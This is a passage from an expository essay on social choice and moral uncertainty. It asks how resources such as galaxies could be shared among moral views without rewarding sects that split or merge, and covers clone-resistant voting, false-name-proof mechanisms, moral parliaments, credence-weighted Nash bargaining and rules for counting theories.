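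These failures are less common in practice. Delemazure studied 1,070 local elections in Scotland, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate. None of the elections contained exact clones, even though parties often ran several candidates. On average, 24% of voters ranked another candidate between the two closest candidates in an election. For pairs that at most a fifth of voters separated in this way, the full requirement held 94% of the time under instant runoff and ranked pairs, compared with 84% under plurality and the Borda count.

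Another dataset is closer to a contest between moral views. Groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from the participants' own opinions on subjects such as climate change and universal basic income. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of the 2,581 groups, about twice the rate expected from random rankings. For near-clones, the full requirement held 85% of the time under instant runoff and 83% under ranked pairs, compared with 73% under plurality and 71% under the Borda count. The clone-resistant rules did better both here and in the Scottish elections, but people competing for galaxies would have more reason than Scottish candidates to look for cases where those rules fail.

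Rankings can also fail to show a resemblance. Suppose the religious tradition divides into two sects of 300, making five views in total, and all 1,000 people rank the five. The 400 outsiders see little difference between the sects and put them side by side. But members of each sect regard the other as idolaters, so they put their own view first and the other sect last. Sixty per cent of people separate the two sects, and bringing them together takes an average of 1.8 swaps per ballot. Delemazure showed that in any election with five candidates, the averages over all pairs are 60% and one swap. By these measures, the two sects are no more alike than a pair of views picked at random.

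The opposite error, treating different candidates as clones, is also possible. In any election with four candidates, there is a pair that at least half the voters rank next to each other, however different the candidates are. Rankings record which views people would rather see succeed, and this is only loosely connected to what those views have in common.

### Sects as voters

In voting theory, clones are options, and the voters are a separate group. Splitting option A into A1 and A2 doesn't change the number of voters, so instant runoff can transfer votes from one clone to the other without adding any. Under the equal-share rule, each view has its own claim, so a new sect adds a new claim.

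Conitzer and colleagues discuss a case in between, in which ethical principles take the place of voters and rank an AI system's possible answers. We can do the same with moral views. Suppose the four views in the example vote on two plans for a galaxy, and the tradition loses by three to one. If it registers as four sects, it wins by four to three. Ranked pairs resists cloned options, but it doesn't prevent a view from gaining votes this way, and neither does any other rule that follows the majority when there are two options.

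The sects' behaviour is more like one participant using several identities. A procedure is false-name-proof if nobody can do better by taking part under several names than by taking part honestly under one. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies this in online auctions, where a second identity needs only a new email address.

A bidder can sometimes save money by posing as several people in auctions that allow bids on combinations of items. In the standard design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, the items go to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the others get. Suppose one bidder values each of two items at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. The first bidder wins both items and pays 12. If she poses as two people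 who each want one item at 7, both identities still win. Without one of them, the rival would have won and got 12, whereas with both present the other identity gets 7. Each identity therefore pays the difference of 5, so she pays 10 in total and saves 2.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind can always give the items to those who value them most. Suppose a rival values the pair at 12, and two separate bidders each value one item at 10. The two should win, and each would still win with any bid above 2. The auction therefore can't charge either much more than 2, or they would bid lower. Now suppose a single bidder values the items at 10 each. She could pose as those two people, so the auction can't charge her much more than 4 for the pair. But then someone who values the items at only 5 each could pretend to value them at 10, win the pair and pay about 4,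 even though the rival values it more.

In the standard auction, bidders gain nothing from using false names when the items are identical and each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. People with linear views might value galaxies this way. If so, they would gain nothing by splitting into several bidders in a sale of interchangeable galaxies, but the sale would divide the galaxies according to wealth. False names could become useful again if some people want an unbroken wilderness and so value neighbouring galaxies more as a set.

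Preventing false names can be expensive. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) considers a buyer who needs a set of components, such as the links of a route across a network, when the owner of one link can present it as several. The paper's mechanism applies a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of participants. With n components, the buyer can overpay by a factor of up to 2ⁿ, and the paper proves that no false-name-proof mechanism does much better in the worst case. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's prize has to shrink at a similar rate.

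### Voting without knowing who is who

False names cause even more trouble in elections. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe a vote in which one person supports A and two support B. The first person can open two more accounts and win by three to two. With two options, their best false-name-proof rule chooses an option if everybody supports it and otherwise flips a coin, so each option has a 50% chance even if 100 people support A and one supports B.

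The reason is easier to see in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025), which assumes that nobody does worse by voting than by staying at home, a condition called participation. Suppose a voter casts a second, identical vote. False-name-proofness means that she can't prefer the new result to the old one. Participation means that a real voter with the same preferences who cast that second vote couldn't prefer the old result to the new one. If there are no ties in her preferences, the result therefore can't change, and a hundred identical votes have the same effect as one.

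Supporters of equal shares already want to ignore the number of adherents, so they might welcome this. But Bonifacio and Fioravanti use "false-name-proofness" for protection against exact copies only, and call protection against any set of extra votes "strong". If organisers count identical views once, the equal-share rule is false-name-proof but not strongly so, because the tradition's sects can register slightly different plans and receive three shares between them.

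Another of their results matters less when resources can be divided. They proved that a rule that always picks one winner can't satisfy false-name-proofness and participation while treating all options alike. When two people want opposite things, such a rule has to favour one of them, but divisible resources can be split equally between them.

Earlier work also covers choosing a set of items when whether people want an item doesn't depend on what else is chosen. Two rules for this are false-name-proof. One includes everything that at least one voter wants, and the other includes only what every voter wants. Moral views could use rules like these to agree on which practices to ban, and a sect would gain nothing by splitting. But the first rule would let the smallest view impose a ban on everyone else, and neither rule helps when two views want the same galaxy for different purposes.

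### From lotteries to shares

A lottery is a closer model of dividing resources. If people with a linear view care only about expected value, they value a 25% chance of controlling everything as much as a guaranteed 25% share. Random dictatorship, in which one voter is drawn at random and decides the outcome, then corresponds to equal shares. Conitzer and Yokoo note that it isn't false-name-proof, since a voter who uses several names has a better chance of being drawn. If views are the voters, splitting a view into several raises its chance of being drawn exactly as it raises its share under the equal-share rule.

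Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, studied voting rules that are based on rankings and may use chance. He identified every such rule that treats all options alike, satisfies participation (no voter does better by abstaining) and gives nobody a reason to cast extra votes. Each of these rules picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if voters disagree.

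Suppose the ballot contains four plans for the future, each the favourite of one of the four views. Whichever two plans come up, the adherents of each prefer their own, so a coin toss decides between them. Every plan has a 25% chance, and registering more sects as voters doesn't change that. Now suppose the tradition adds two more versions of its plan, making six plans in total, and its members prefer all three versions to anything else. The other three views' plans each have a one in six chance, and the tradition's combined chance doubles to 50%.

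Conitzer's rules therefore resist false voters but not cloned options, and ranked pairs does the reverse. Under the equal-share rule, a new view adds both a claimant and a plan, so organisers would need both protections. Conitzer's theorem and the example of the four plans together imply that no rule can provide both if it uses only rankings, treats all options alike and satisfies participation. Organisers would need further information, such as how many people hold each view or how much the views differ.

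Other work on false names changes the conditions of voting instead of the voting rule. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) study which rules can resist false names when an extra vote has a cost. Fees work poorly, though, when the prize is most of the universe. Conitzer and Yokoo also review ways to check identity directly. One uses links in a social network, because a cheat can easily create false members and connect them to each other but can't easily persuade real members to connect to them.

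In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking the identities of only some participants. The organisers look at the reported preferences, check whether certain groups of reports came from different people, and discard some of the reports that fail the check. With enough well-chosen checks, nobody gains from using several names.

Such a check works because two accounts either belong to the same person or they don't. Investigators can find out whether two sects share a leader or a bank account, but even independent sects may hold the same moral view.

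## Bargaining and credence: weights that survive splitting

If splitting a moral view also divided its weight, organisers wouldn't need to know whether two sects hold the same view. Credence divides in this way. Philosophers have based several decision procedures on it, mostly for a single person who is unsure which moral view is correct.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested that a person unsure which moral view is right should imagine a parliament. Each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Suppose she gives total utilitarianism a 10% credence and egoism 90%. The delegates will mostly vote for whatever is best for her, but the few utilitarians can give up their influence on most questions in return for support on the one they care about most. She might then donate part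 of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

Newberry and Ord (2021) developed the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities has since turned it into an online tool. If someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and the parliament has 100 seats, utilitarianism gets 90 of them. Newberry and Ord point out that splitting utilitarianism into ten varieties with nine delegates each makes no difference, as long as the varieties agree about the decision at hand. If she instead followed the view she found most probable, a rule called My Favourite Theory, the same split would make her follow a rival view with 10% credence, because each variety would have only 9%.

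Merging is equally harmless. If utilitarians and friends of wild nature have 10 seats each, they have 20 after a merger, and nobody else gains or loses a seat. A small parliament would have the same rounding problems as Jefferson's and Adams's methods, but an imaginary parliament can have as many seats as necessary.

The delegates also need a voting rule. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. In their example, a diner is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that favours the pie and 60% spread across views that condemn it. One of those views, with 10%, also condemns the clams. Delegates who strongly object to a dish will make concessions to keep it out of the draw. Newberry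 and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, which few of them rank first but none strongly opposes.

A lottery might still pick an option that almost everybody rejects. To avoid this, Bostrom's proposal and Newberry and Ord's both have the delegates bargain and vote as if there will be a lottery, although the option with the most votes actually wins. But this brings back a clone problem. Suppose the religious tradition has 60 of the 100 seats, and its three equal sects want slightly different plans for a galaxy. In a real lottery, each plan has a 20% chance, so the tradition's total is still 60%. If the option with the most votes wins and each sect votes for its own plan, the other 40 delegates can win by agreeing on a single plan. The sects could prevent this by uniting behind one plan, but delegates who expect a lottery have less reason to do so. Dividing seats by credence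 preserves a view's total votes when it splits, but the voting rule determines whether those votes remain effective.

### Nash bargaining with equal and unequal weights

Newberry and Ord don't specify what deals the delegates would reach. Economists often answer such questions with a method that John Nash published in 1950. Nash established it for two parties, and Ray and Vohra (2025) note that it extends easily to any number.

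We measure each party's gain from a deal against the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal for which the product of these gains is largest.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that single out this solution:

- Measuring a party's gains on a different scale doesn't change the deal.
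- No other deal is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing a deal that the parties wouldn't have chosen changes nothing.

The third condition is a problem when someone can add parties. Suppose n linear views divide one unit of resources, and all of them get nothing if they fail to agree. If one party has more than another, moving a little from the larger share to the smaller raises the product of the shares. For example, 0.6 × 0.4 is 0.24, while 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The product is therefore largest when everyone has 1/n, so Nash bargaining leads to the equal-share rule.

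Suppose there are only two views, the religious tradition and the Kantians, and let a be the tradition's share. The product of their shares, a(1 − a), is largest when a is a half. If the tradition sends two negotiators who want the same thing, its gain enters the product twice, and a²(1 − a) is largest when a is two thirds. If the two negotiators instead represent rival sects that want separate resources, each of the three parties gets a third, so the sects again have two thirds between them. In general, splitting raises a group's total share by as much as it does under the equal-share rule.

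Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a weighted version in which each gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in that view. If she has 50% credence in each of the two views, the product is

a^0.5 × (1 − a)^0.5,

which is again largest when a is a half. If she lists the tradition twice, with 25% credence each time, the product becomes

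a^0.25 × a^0.25 × (1 − a)^0.5.

This is the same expression as before, because x^α × x^β = x^(α+β). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that their solution is therefore independent of clones.

Their remark applies to identical copies. Rival sects have different gains, so we can't combine the exponents this way. If every view values resources linearly, though, each party's share equals its credence, so the sects get 25% each and the Kantians keep 50%. This may not hold for other views, because a party's attitude to risk also affects its share.

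Credence doesn't determine the disagreement point either. When countries negotiate, this point is what will happen if they fail to agree, but views inside one person's head don't literally negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including doing nothing, drawing a view at random with probability equal to its credence, and giving every view the worst result available to it.

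They also found that the solution depends on how a person divides up her decisions. In their example, Jenny is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give a budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Each view cares much more about one decision than the other:

| Jenny's choices | Value to the utilitarian view | Value to the common-sense view |
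|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for each, which has an expected value of zero on both views. If she treats them as a single decision, the solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should treat everything she can decide at once as one decision. In dividing the future, it would matter whether people bargained over all the galaxies together or one at a time. Weighted bargaining removes the reward for splitting views, but someone still has to decide what counts as one decision.

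Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a different rule, which chooses the option with the highest average value across views, weighted by the person's credence in each. That rule also survives splitting, but it needs a common scale for comparing what different views call good, and many philosophers doubt that such a scale exists.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

In an equal-weight bargain, people who gain by splitting should expect to lose by merging. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, credits the economist John Harsanyi with pointing out in 1977 that someone can do worse in a bloc than alone.

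Suppose three people must all agree on how to divide a sum of money, and each would get a third. If two of them form a bloc that negotiates as one party, the bloc gets half and each of its members gets a quarter. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) give the general formula in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, where each of p blocs gets 1/p and its members divide that equally.

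The formula comes from a version of Nash's method for bargaining between groups, which Chae and Heidhues devised in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*. This version treats a bloc as a single player whose preferences combine those of its members. In the product, each person's gain is raised to the power of one divided by the size of their bloc. A person bargaining alone has an exponent of 1, and each member of a two-person bloc has an exponent of 1/2. The exponents in a bloc therefore add up to 1, however many members it has.

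Chae and Heidhues attribute the loss to "rights to talk". Two people who form a bloc have one such right instead of two, which strengthens the position of everyone outside the bloc. Vidal-Puga interprets a right to talk as a chance to make a proposal. In his model, each bloc first agrees on a proposal. One bloc's proposal is then drawn at random, and the other blocs vote on it. If every bloc has the same chance in the draw, people lose chances to propose when they join a larger bloc. Vidal-Puga therefore makes a bloc's chance proportional to its size, so nobody loses a right to talk by joining.

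Vidal-Puga tests both versions on an example in which a bloc can sometimes gain. Two partners can each earn 1 alone, a third person can earn about 2.69 alone, and all three can earn about 5.19 by cooperating. The result depends on what the partners could earn together without the third person:

| What the partners could earn as a pair | Each partner's expected share, bargaining separately | As a bloc, equal chances for blocs | As a bloc, chances proportional to size |
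|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

When the pair could earn 2.5, the partners would do better leaving together than separately, and forming a bloc benefits them even if they lose a right to talk. When private information limits the pair to 2, they gain nothing extra by leaving together, and a bloc benefits them only if they keep both rights to talk.

Chae and Heidhues likewise found that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everybody agrees, but can be profitable in other cases. The utilitarians and the friends of wild nature would therefore lose by negotiating as one party if the division of space required every view's consent, but they might gain if the two groups could settle part of space without anyone else's permission. How much they might gain is hard to say because, as Ray and Vohra explain,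 economists still have no widely applicable theory of bargaining when smaller groups have alternatives of their own.

Other models give groups different weights. Chae and Moulin (2010), in *Bargaining among groups*, describe a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a fixed exponent. With an exponent of zero, every group has equal weight and the paradox appears. With an exponent of one, a merged group keeps the combined weight of its members. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Bitcoin rewards.

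But bargaining may not give larger groups more unless the rules require it. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, modelled two groups that divide a fixed amount and must each approve the deal by an internal vote. A group's total share didn't depend on its size, but it rose with the majority the group required for approval. A church that needed 90% of its members to accept a treaty could therefore get more than an equally large church that needed 60%. Even if the number of views were fixed, their adherents could gain by requiring a larger majority to approve a deal.

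### Dividing a budget by credence

A simpler proposal divides the resources by credence before any bargaining starts. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a view that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks it appropriate for her to give 60% of the money to health and 40% to future generations.

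Lloyd objects that weighted Nash bargaining gives this answer only in some cases. Suppose the health view is cautious and values a share of the money in proportion to the square root of that share, while the other view is linear. Suppose also that the banker will draw a view at random if the talks fail. The health view's representative would then settle for only about half of the money to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a view should lose resources because it is cautious.

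Under Lloyd's proposal, each view's representative instead owns a share of the budget equal to the banker's credence in the view, and the representatives may trade. If the banker splits the health view into two versions with 30% credence each, their representatives each own 30% of the budget, so together they still own 60%. When the options can't be divided, the representatives own lottery tickets rather than budget shares, and the two versions' combined chance of winning also stays the same.

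Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a similar scheme and show why trade is useful. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which condemns creating new people. The utilitarian representative would spend half of her money on a fertility charity and the anti-natalist would spend the other half on contraception, so their efforts would cancel out. Both see some value in mosquito nets that protect children from malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions spent on fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the results are worth

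10f − 10c + 3m to the utilitarian, and
−10f + 10c + 3m to the anti-natalist.

Without a deal, both get zero. If they spend everything on nets, both get 3, and this is the Nash solution.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal weights to choose the deal. The difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted version matters when a view is split, though they call it unimportant for their purposes. Suppose Jane splits her 50% credence in total utilitarianism equally between two identical versions. Their representatives still own half of the money between them, but the utilitarian gain now enters the product twice. By our calculation, the best deal then moves about 1% of Jane's money from nets to the fertility charity. With ten versions at 5% each, it moves about 17%. Using the credences as exponents would prevent this, since the ten exponents would add up to the original 50%.

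Lloyd uses another method to choose deals. It considers only deals that can't be improved for one representative without harming another and that leave nobody worse off than having no deal. For each representative, a deal's score is the fraction of these deals that are no better for them. The method picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. Adding exact copies of a representative changes nothing, because they have the same scores as the original. But a view can still gain by splitting into rival sects. If three representatives divide a surplus that each wants for a separate purpose, each gets a third, so two sects together get two thirds instead of the half that their undivided view would have received. Dividing the budget by credence therefore protects what each view starts with, but its share of the gains from trade also needs protection.

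### Whose credence?

Parliamentary seats, exponents and starting budgets resist splitting because they all divide a fixed total of credence, so a new sect can gain credence only if another view loses it. The equal-share rule doesn't divide credence, so it lacks this protection. Its supporters could adopt credence weights, but then a view that almost everyone thought absurd would receive almost nothing, however sincerely its few adherents believed in it.

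They would also have to decide whose credences to use. The banker and Jane are each spending their own money, so their own credences are the obvious choice. There is no such obvious choice when a thousand people divide the future, because each person has their own credences.

One option is to average people's credences in each view. If everyone in the example is certain of their own view, the averages match the shares under the headcount rule. If everyone instead gives 70% to their own view and 10% to each of the others, the religious tradition gets 46%, the Kantians 22%, and the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature 16% each. More doubt brings the shares closer to equality. But people who care about their own view's share would have a reason to hide their doubts, and if everyone reported certainty, the shares would again match those under the headcount rule.

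Organisers could instead average the credences within each view's group of adherents and then give every group equal weight. In the example with doubt, each view would get 25%. This protects small views, but the organisers would first have to count the views. They could also rely on a panel of philosophers or an AI adviser, but a view's share would then depend on who chose the panel or trained the adviser.

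Credences also change as people hear new arguments. Lloyd thinks a person shouldn't be "governed by the dead hand of her past credences" and would recalculate the shares using her current ones. A donor can do this with next year's budget, but it would be much harder to take back a galaxy after people had settled it.

Supporters of equal shares might reply that nobody knows which view is correct, so everyone should start with equal credence in each, or 25% if there are four. This is the equal-share rule with a different justification, and listing the three sects separately would again double the tradition's total. Similarly, someone who divides her credence equally among egoism and ten varieties of utilitarianism has about 91% credence in utilitarianism, but she would have only 50% if she listed utilitarianism once.

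Investors make a similar mistake with savings plans. Lloyd cites evidence that people often divide their money equally among whatever funds a provider offers. Many put four fifths of their savings into bonds when offered four bond funds and one share fund, and similar investors often put four fifths into shares when those numbers are reversed. Lloyd calls this irrational at first sight, but thinks the intuition in favour of dividing a charitable budget by credence holds up better on reflection. Even if that is right, people might form their credences in moral views the same way, by spreading them equally over whatever list they see. Their credences would still add up to 100%, but anyone who could add entries to the list could move credence between views.

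Later arguments wouldn't necessarily correct for the starting list. Suppose people find an argument that supports all three sects equally and is three times as likely to be sound if the tradition is right as it is if any one of its rivals is right. If the tradition was first counted as one view out of four, its credence rises from 25% to 50%. If it was counted as three views out of six, its credence rises from 50% to 75%, and people can't use the argument to work out which starting point was correct.

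Dividing a single 25% among the sects would avoid the problem, but the organisers would first have to decide that the sects are branches of one view.

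## Counting views by what they tell people to do

Most of what philosophers have written about telling moral views apart comes from arguments over My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever view one finds most probable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, remarks that many people roughly follow this rule, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. The rule also needs no common scale for comparing value across views. But to follow it, people need to know which view they find most probable, and that can depend on which views they list as separate.

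In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) credits the philosopher Toby Ord with discovering this problem. In his example, Sophie must decide whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a non-consequentialist view that forbids it. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms and divides her 60% evenly between them.

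| Sophie's list | Her favourite | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism 60%, non-consequentialism 40% | Utilitarianism | Kill one to save ten |
| Utilitarianism-1 30%, utilitarianism-2 30%, non-consequentialism 40% | Non-consequentialism | Refrain |

Both forms of utilitarianism still require the killing, and Sophie is still 60% sure that one of them is right, but under the rule she should now refrain.

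Splitting a view hurts it here but helps it under the equal-share rule. A shrewd utilitarian would therefore tell Sophie that utilitarianism is one view, but tell organisers dividing the future equally that it is two.

In their 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman replied to the charge that any way of counting theories is arbitrary. They proposed that a person should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if she is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This test suits My Favourite Theory because people use that rule only to decide what to do, so a difference that never affects a decision doesn't matter. Sophie's two utilitarianisms count as one theory with 60% credence if they differ only in wording, but as two theories with 30% each if she might one day face a choice on which they disagree.

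### A hundred Kantianisms

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) object in *Moral Uncertainty* that anyone who applies this test will have a tiny credence in even their favourite theory. Their example is Tracy, who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she spreads 98% of her credence evenly over 98 versions, which disagree only in very rare cases, and gives the other 2% to utilitarianism. She can choose a large benefit distributed unequally or a slightly smaller one distributed equally. All 98 versions favour the equal distribution, but each has only 1% of her credence, so under My Favourite Theory she follows utilitarianism and chooses the unequal one.

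The same problem can arise for Kantianism. Suppose it has a hundred versions that differ only in how terrible a disaster must be before someone may lie to prevent it. A person with 0.99% credence in each version and 1% in utilitarianism would have to act as a utilitarian, even though she is 99% sure that some version of Kantianism is correct.

Gustafsson replies that an objection of this kind must rest on one of two ideas. It might rest on the idea that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which philosophers call My Favourite Option. Under that rule, a person adds up her credence in all the views that permit an option, so it makes no difference how she lists the views. But the rule can lead her round in a circle. MacAskill gives an example in which Ursula divides her credence among three views that rank four options as follows:

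| View | Ursula's credence | Options from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 33% | A, A′, B, C |
| View 2 | 33% | B, C, A, A′ |
| View 3 | 34% | C, A, A′, B |

Ursula starts with A. If offered C in exchange, she accepts, because C ranks higher on views 2 and 3. She then trades C for B, which ranks higher on views 1 and 2, and B for A′, which ranks higher on views 1 and 3. She ends up with A′, which ranks below A on all three views. If she foresaw the offers, she could stop early, but MacAskill shows that a trader who keeps repeating the offers she refuses can still get her to A′.

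Alternatively, the objection might rest on a sense that the hundred Kantianisms belong together. In that case, Gustafsson says, there is a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He also considers the complaint that the test is biased against any theory containing a number whose value is unsettled, because nobody will have much credence in any one exact value. He thinks the bias may be deserved, since having to pick an arbitrary number is a weakness in a moral theory.

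MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord still find the verdict about Tracy plainly wrong. They don't endorse doing whatever is most likely to be right, because they would weight each view's credence by how much is at stake according to that view. In *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) doubt that any way of dividing up theories is privileged.

Gustafsson has given up My Favourite Theory, but for a different reason. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two views, A and B, and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She doesn't know which. Afterwards she will choose between an option worth 5 on the view she then favours and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she always picks the first option. If A is correct, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value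 of this policy on A is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation gives 3.4 on B. Always picking the second option would be worth 4 on both views. This defeats the rule for acting but not the test for counting theories, which organisers could use without the rule.

If they did, the hundred Kantianisms would count as a hundred views, since somebody may one day face a disaster on which they disagree. If utilitarianism were the only other view, the Kantians would get 100 of the 101 shares. This would reverse the bias that Gustafsson defends. A doctrine with two unsettled numbers, each with ten possible values, would get a hundred shares, while total utilitarianism, which has no such number, would get one.

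His other reply applies better here. Anyone who objects that the Kantians have done nothing to earn 99% of the future is assuming that the Kantians share a single view, and should be able to state the rule for counting it as one. My Favourite Option doesn't avoid this problem, because it works by adding up credence. If organisers added up adherents in the same way, grouping them by the use of resources they favour, they would be following the headcount rule.

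Christian Tarsney suggests a coarser version of My Favourite Theory, in which a person groups all the theories whose values she can put on a common scale, then follows the group with the most credence. Applied to equal shares, this would merge many views that measure value in welfare and leave the Kantians in a separate group. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that grouping doesn't help Tracy if her versions of prioritarianism have no common scale. The organisers would also have to settle which views are comparable, and philosophers disagree about that at least as much as about how many views there are.

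### When the choice is about the whole future

A private person can sometimes merge quite different views under Gustafsson and Torpman's test. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of welfare, and average utilitarians want the highest average. As Greaves and Ord point out, the two views agree whenever the number of people who will ever live is fixed. Someone certain that none of her choices would affect that number could treat the two views as one.

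The total and average views can imply different choices about settling a galaxy. Greaves and Ord imagine settling 100,000 planets for an average of 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on each planet and lives half as good as those on Earth. To launch the project, people on Earth would accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. On the total view, the gain is a hundred million times the loss, but on the average view, adding so many mediocre lives would probably make things worse.

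Certainty is also a very high standard. Two views are separate if there is even one chance in a billion that a disagreement will ever come up, and adherents who control part of the universe for billions of years will face a great many choices. The test can still merge some views, including those that reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Two sects that disagree only about which of two dead men was the founder's rightful successor hold one view if the answer affects nothing that anyone will do. But if one sect thinks the other's worship is idolatry, they hold separate views, because they will want to build different temples.

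If applied strictly, the test may therefore produce nearly as many views as there are people. Suppose each of the thousand people in the example has some wish about the use of a galaxy that nobody else fully shares. Then there are a thousand views with one adherent each, and each view gets 0.1% of the future. The 600 members of the religious tradition together control 60%, as they would under the headcount rule. The minimum-size rule had a similar effect because people split up to gain an advantage, but here everyone is sincere.

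The organisers must also decide whose certainty matters. Gustafsson and Torpman wrote their test for one person thinking about her own future choices, so two theories can count as one for a village doctor but as two for a minister of health. When a thousand people share the future, the most powerful will face the widest range of choices, and their situation would determine the count for everyone.

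The choices people face depend on the size of their share, so the test can fail to give an answer. Suppose two branches of the religious tradition agree about how to use the first 22% of all resources but disagree about anything beyond that. If organisers count them as one view among four, the branches hold 25% together and face a choice they disagree about, so the test counts them as two views. But if organisers count them as two views among five, each branch holds 20% and never faces that choice, so the test counts them as one. Real doctrines rarely have such a convenient threshold, but some people have ambitions they could pursue only with a very large share.

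### Agreement about rankings, amounts and first choices

Organisers could compare the views directly instead of guessing which choices people will face. MacAskill treats a moral theory as a ranking of the options in every possible decision, though he allows that there may be more to a theory than this. We could count two views as one if their rankings are always the same. This is close to applying Gustafsson and Torpman's test to every possible choice. Some choices offer only two options, so views that never disagree about what to choose must rank every pair of options the same way.

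A stricter test also requires views to agree about how much better one option is than another. MacAskill calls a theory ordinal if it only ranks options, and cardinal if it also compares the sizes of the differences between them. Doubling every value or adding ten to every value doesn't change the view, because the differences keep the same proportions, just as they do when we convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

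The stricter test separates views that disagree about risk. Suppose one group values a future by its total welfare and another by the square root of that total. They rank outcomes that are certain identically. But suppose they can choose between a future with a certain welfare of 100 and a coin toss between 225 and 0. The first group values the coin toss at 112.5 and the certain future at 100, so it takes the coin toss. The second values the coin toss at 7.5 and the certain future at 10, so it refuses. If the organisers had given the two groups a single share because their rankings matched, the groups would disagree about how to use it.

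A third possibility is to count views as the same if their adherents would most like to use the resources in the same way. This is attractive when the organisers are handing out resources, because people who agree about the best use have nothing to quarrel over as long as that use is available. It joins some views that the ranking test separates. For example, a utilitarian and a prioritarian might have to divide supplies among people with identical needs, each of whom gains less from every extra unit. Both would divide the supplies equally, but if that were impossible, they would disagree about many of the choices between unequal divisions.

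This test also separates some views that the other tests count as one. Two egoists both believe that each person should pursue her own good. MacAskill's description of an option includes who is choosing it, so egoism ranks each egoist's options by the same principle and counts as one theory. But each egoist wants the galaxy for herself, so this test counts two views.

| Pair of views | Same ranking? | Same sizes of difference? | Same preferred use? |
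|---|---|---|---|
| A view, and the same view with every value doubled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total welfare, and the square root of total welfare | Yes | No | Yes, if outcomes are certain |
| Utilitarian and prioritarian, dividing supplies among identical people | No | No | Yes |
| Two egoists who each want the same galaxy | Yes | Yes | No |

For the utilitarian and the prioritarian, requiring the same preferred use is a looser test than requiring the same ranking, but for the egoists it is tighter. Organisers therefore can't simply start with a loose test and tighten it until the count looks sensible. The egoists seem to be the better guide for dividing resources, because a single share would be of little use to two people who each want all of it, however closely their principles match. But if two egoists count as two views, a million egoists would count as a million views.

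### A different view for every number

The hundred Kantianisms at least came to a definite number. Critical-level utilitarianism, a family of views about how many people there should be, doesn't. Its adherents value a population by taking each life's welfare w, subtracting a constant c called the critical level, and adding up the results:

V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

If c is zero, this is total utilitarianism. Some philosophers want a higher level because total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. With a positive critical level, lives below that level lower the total, so adding more of them never helps.

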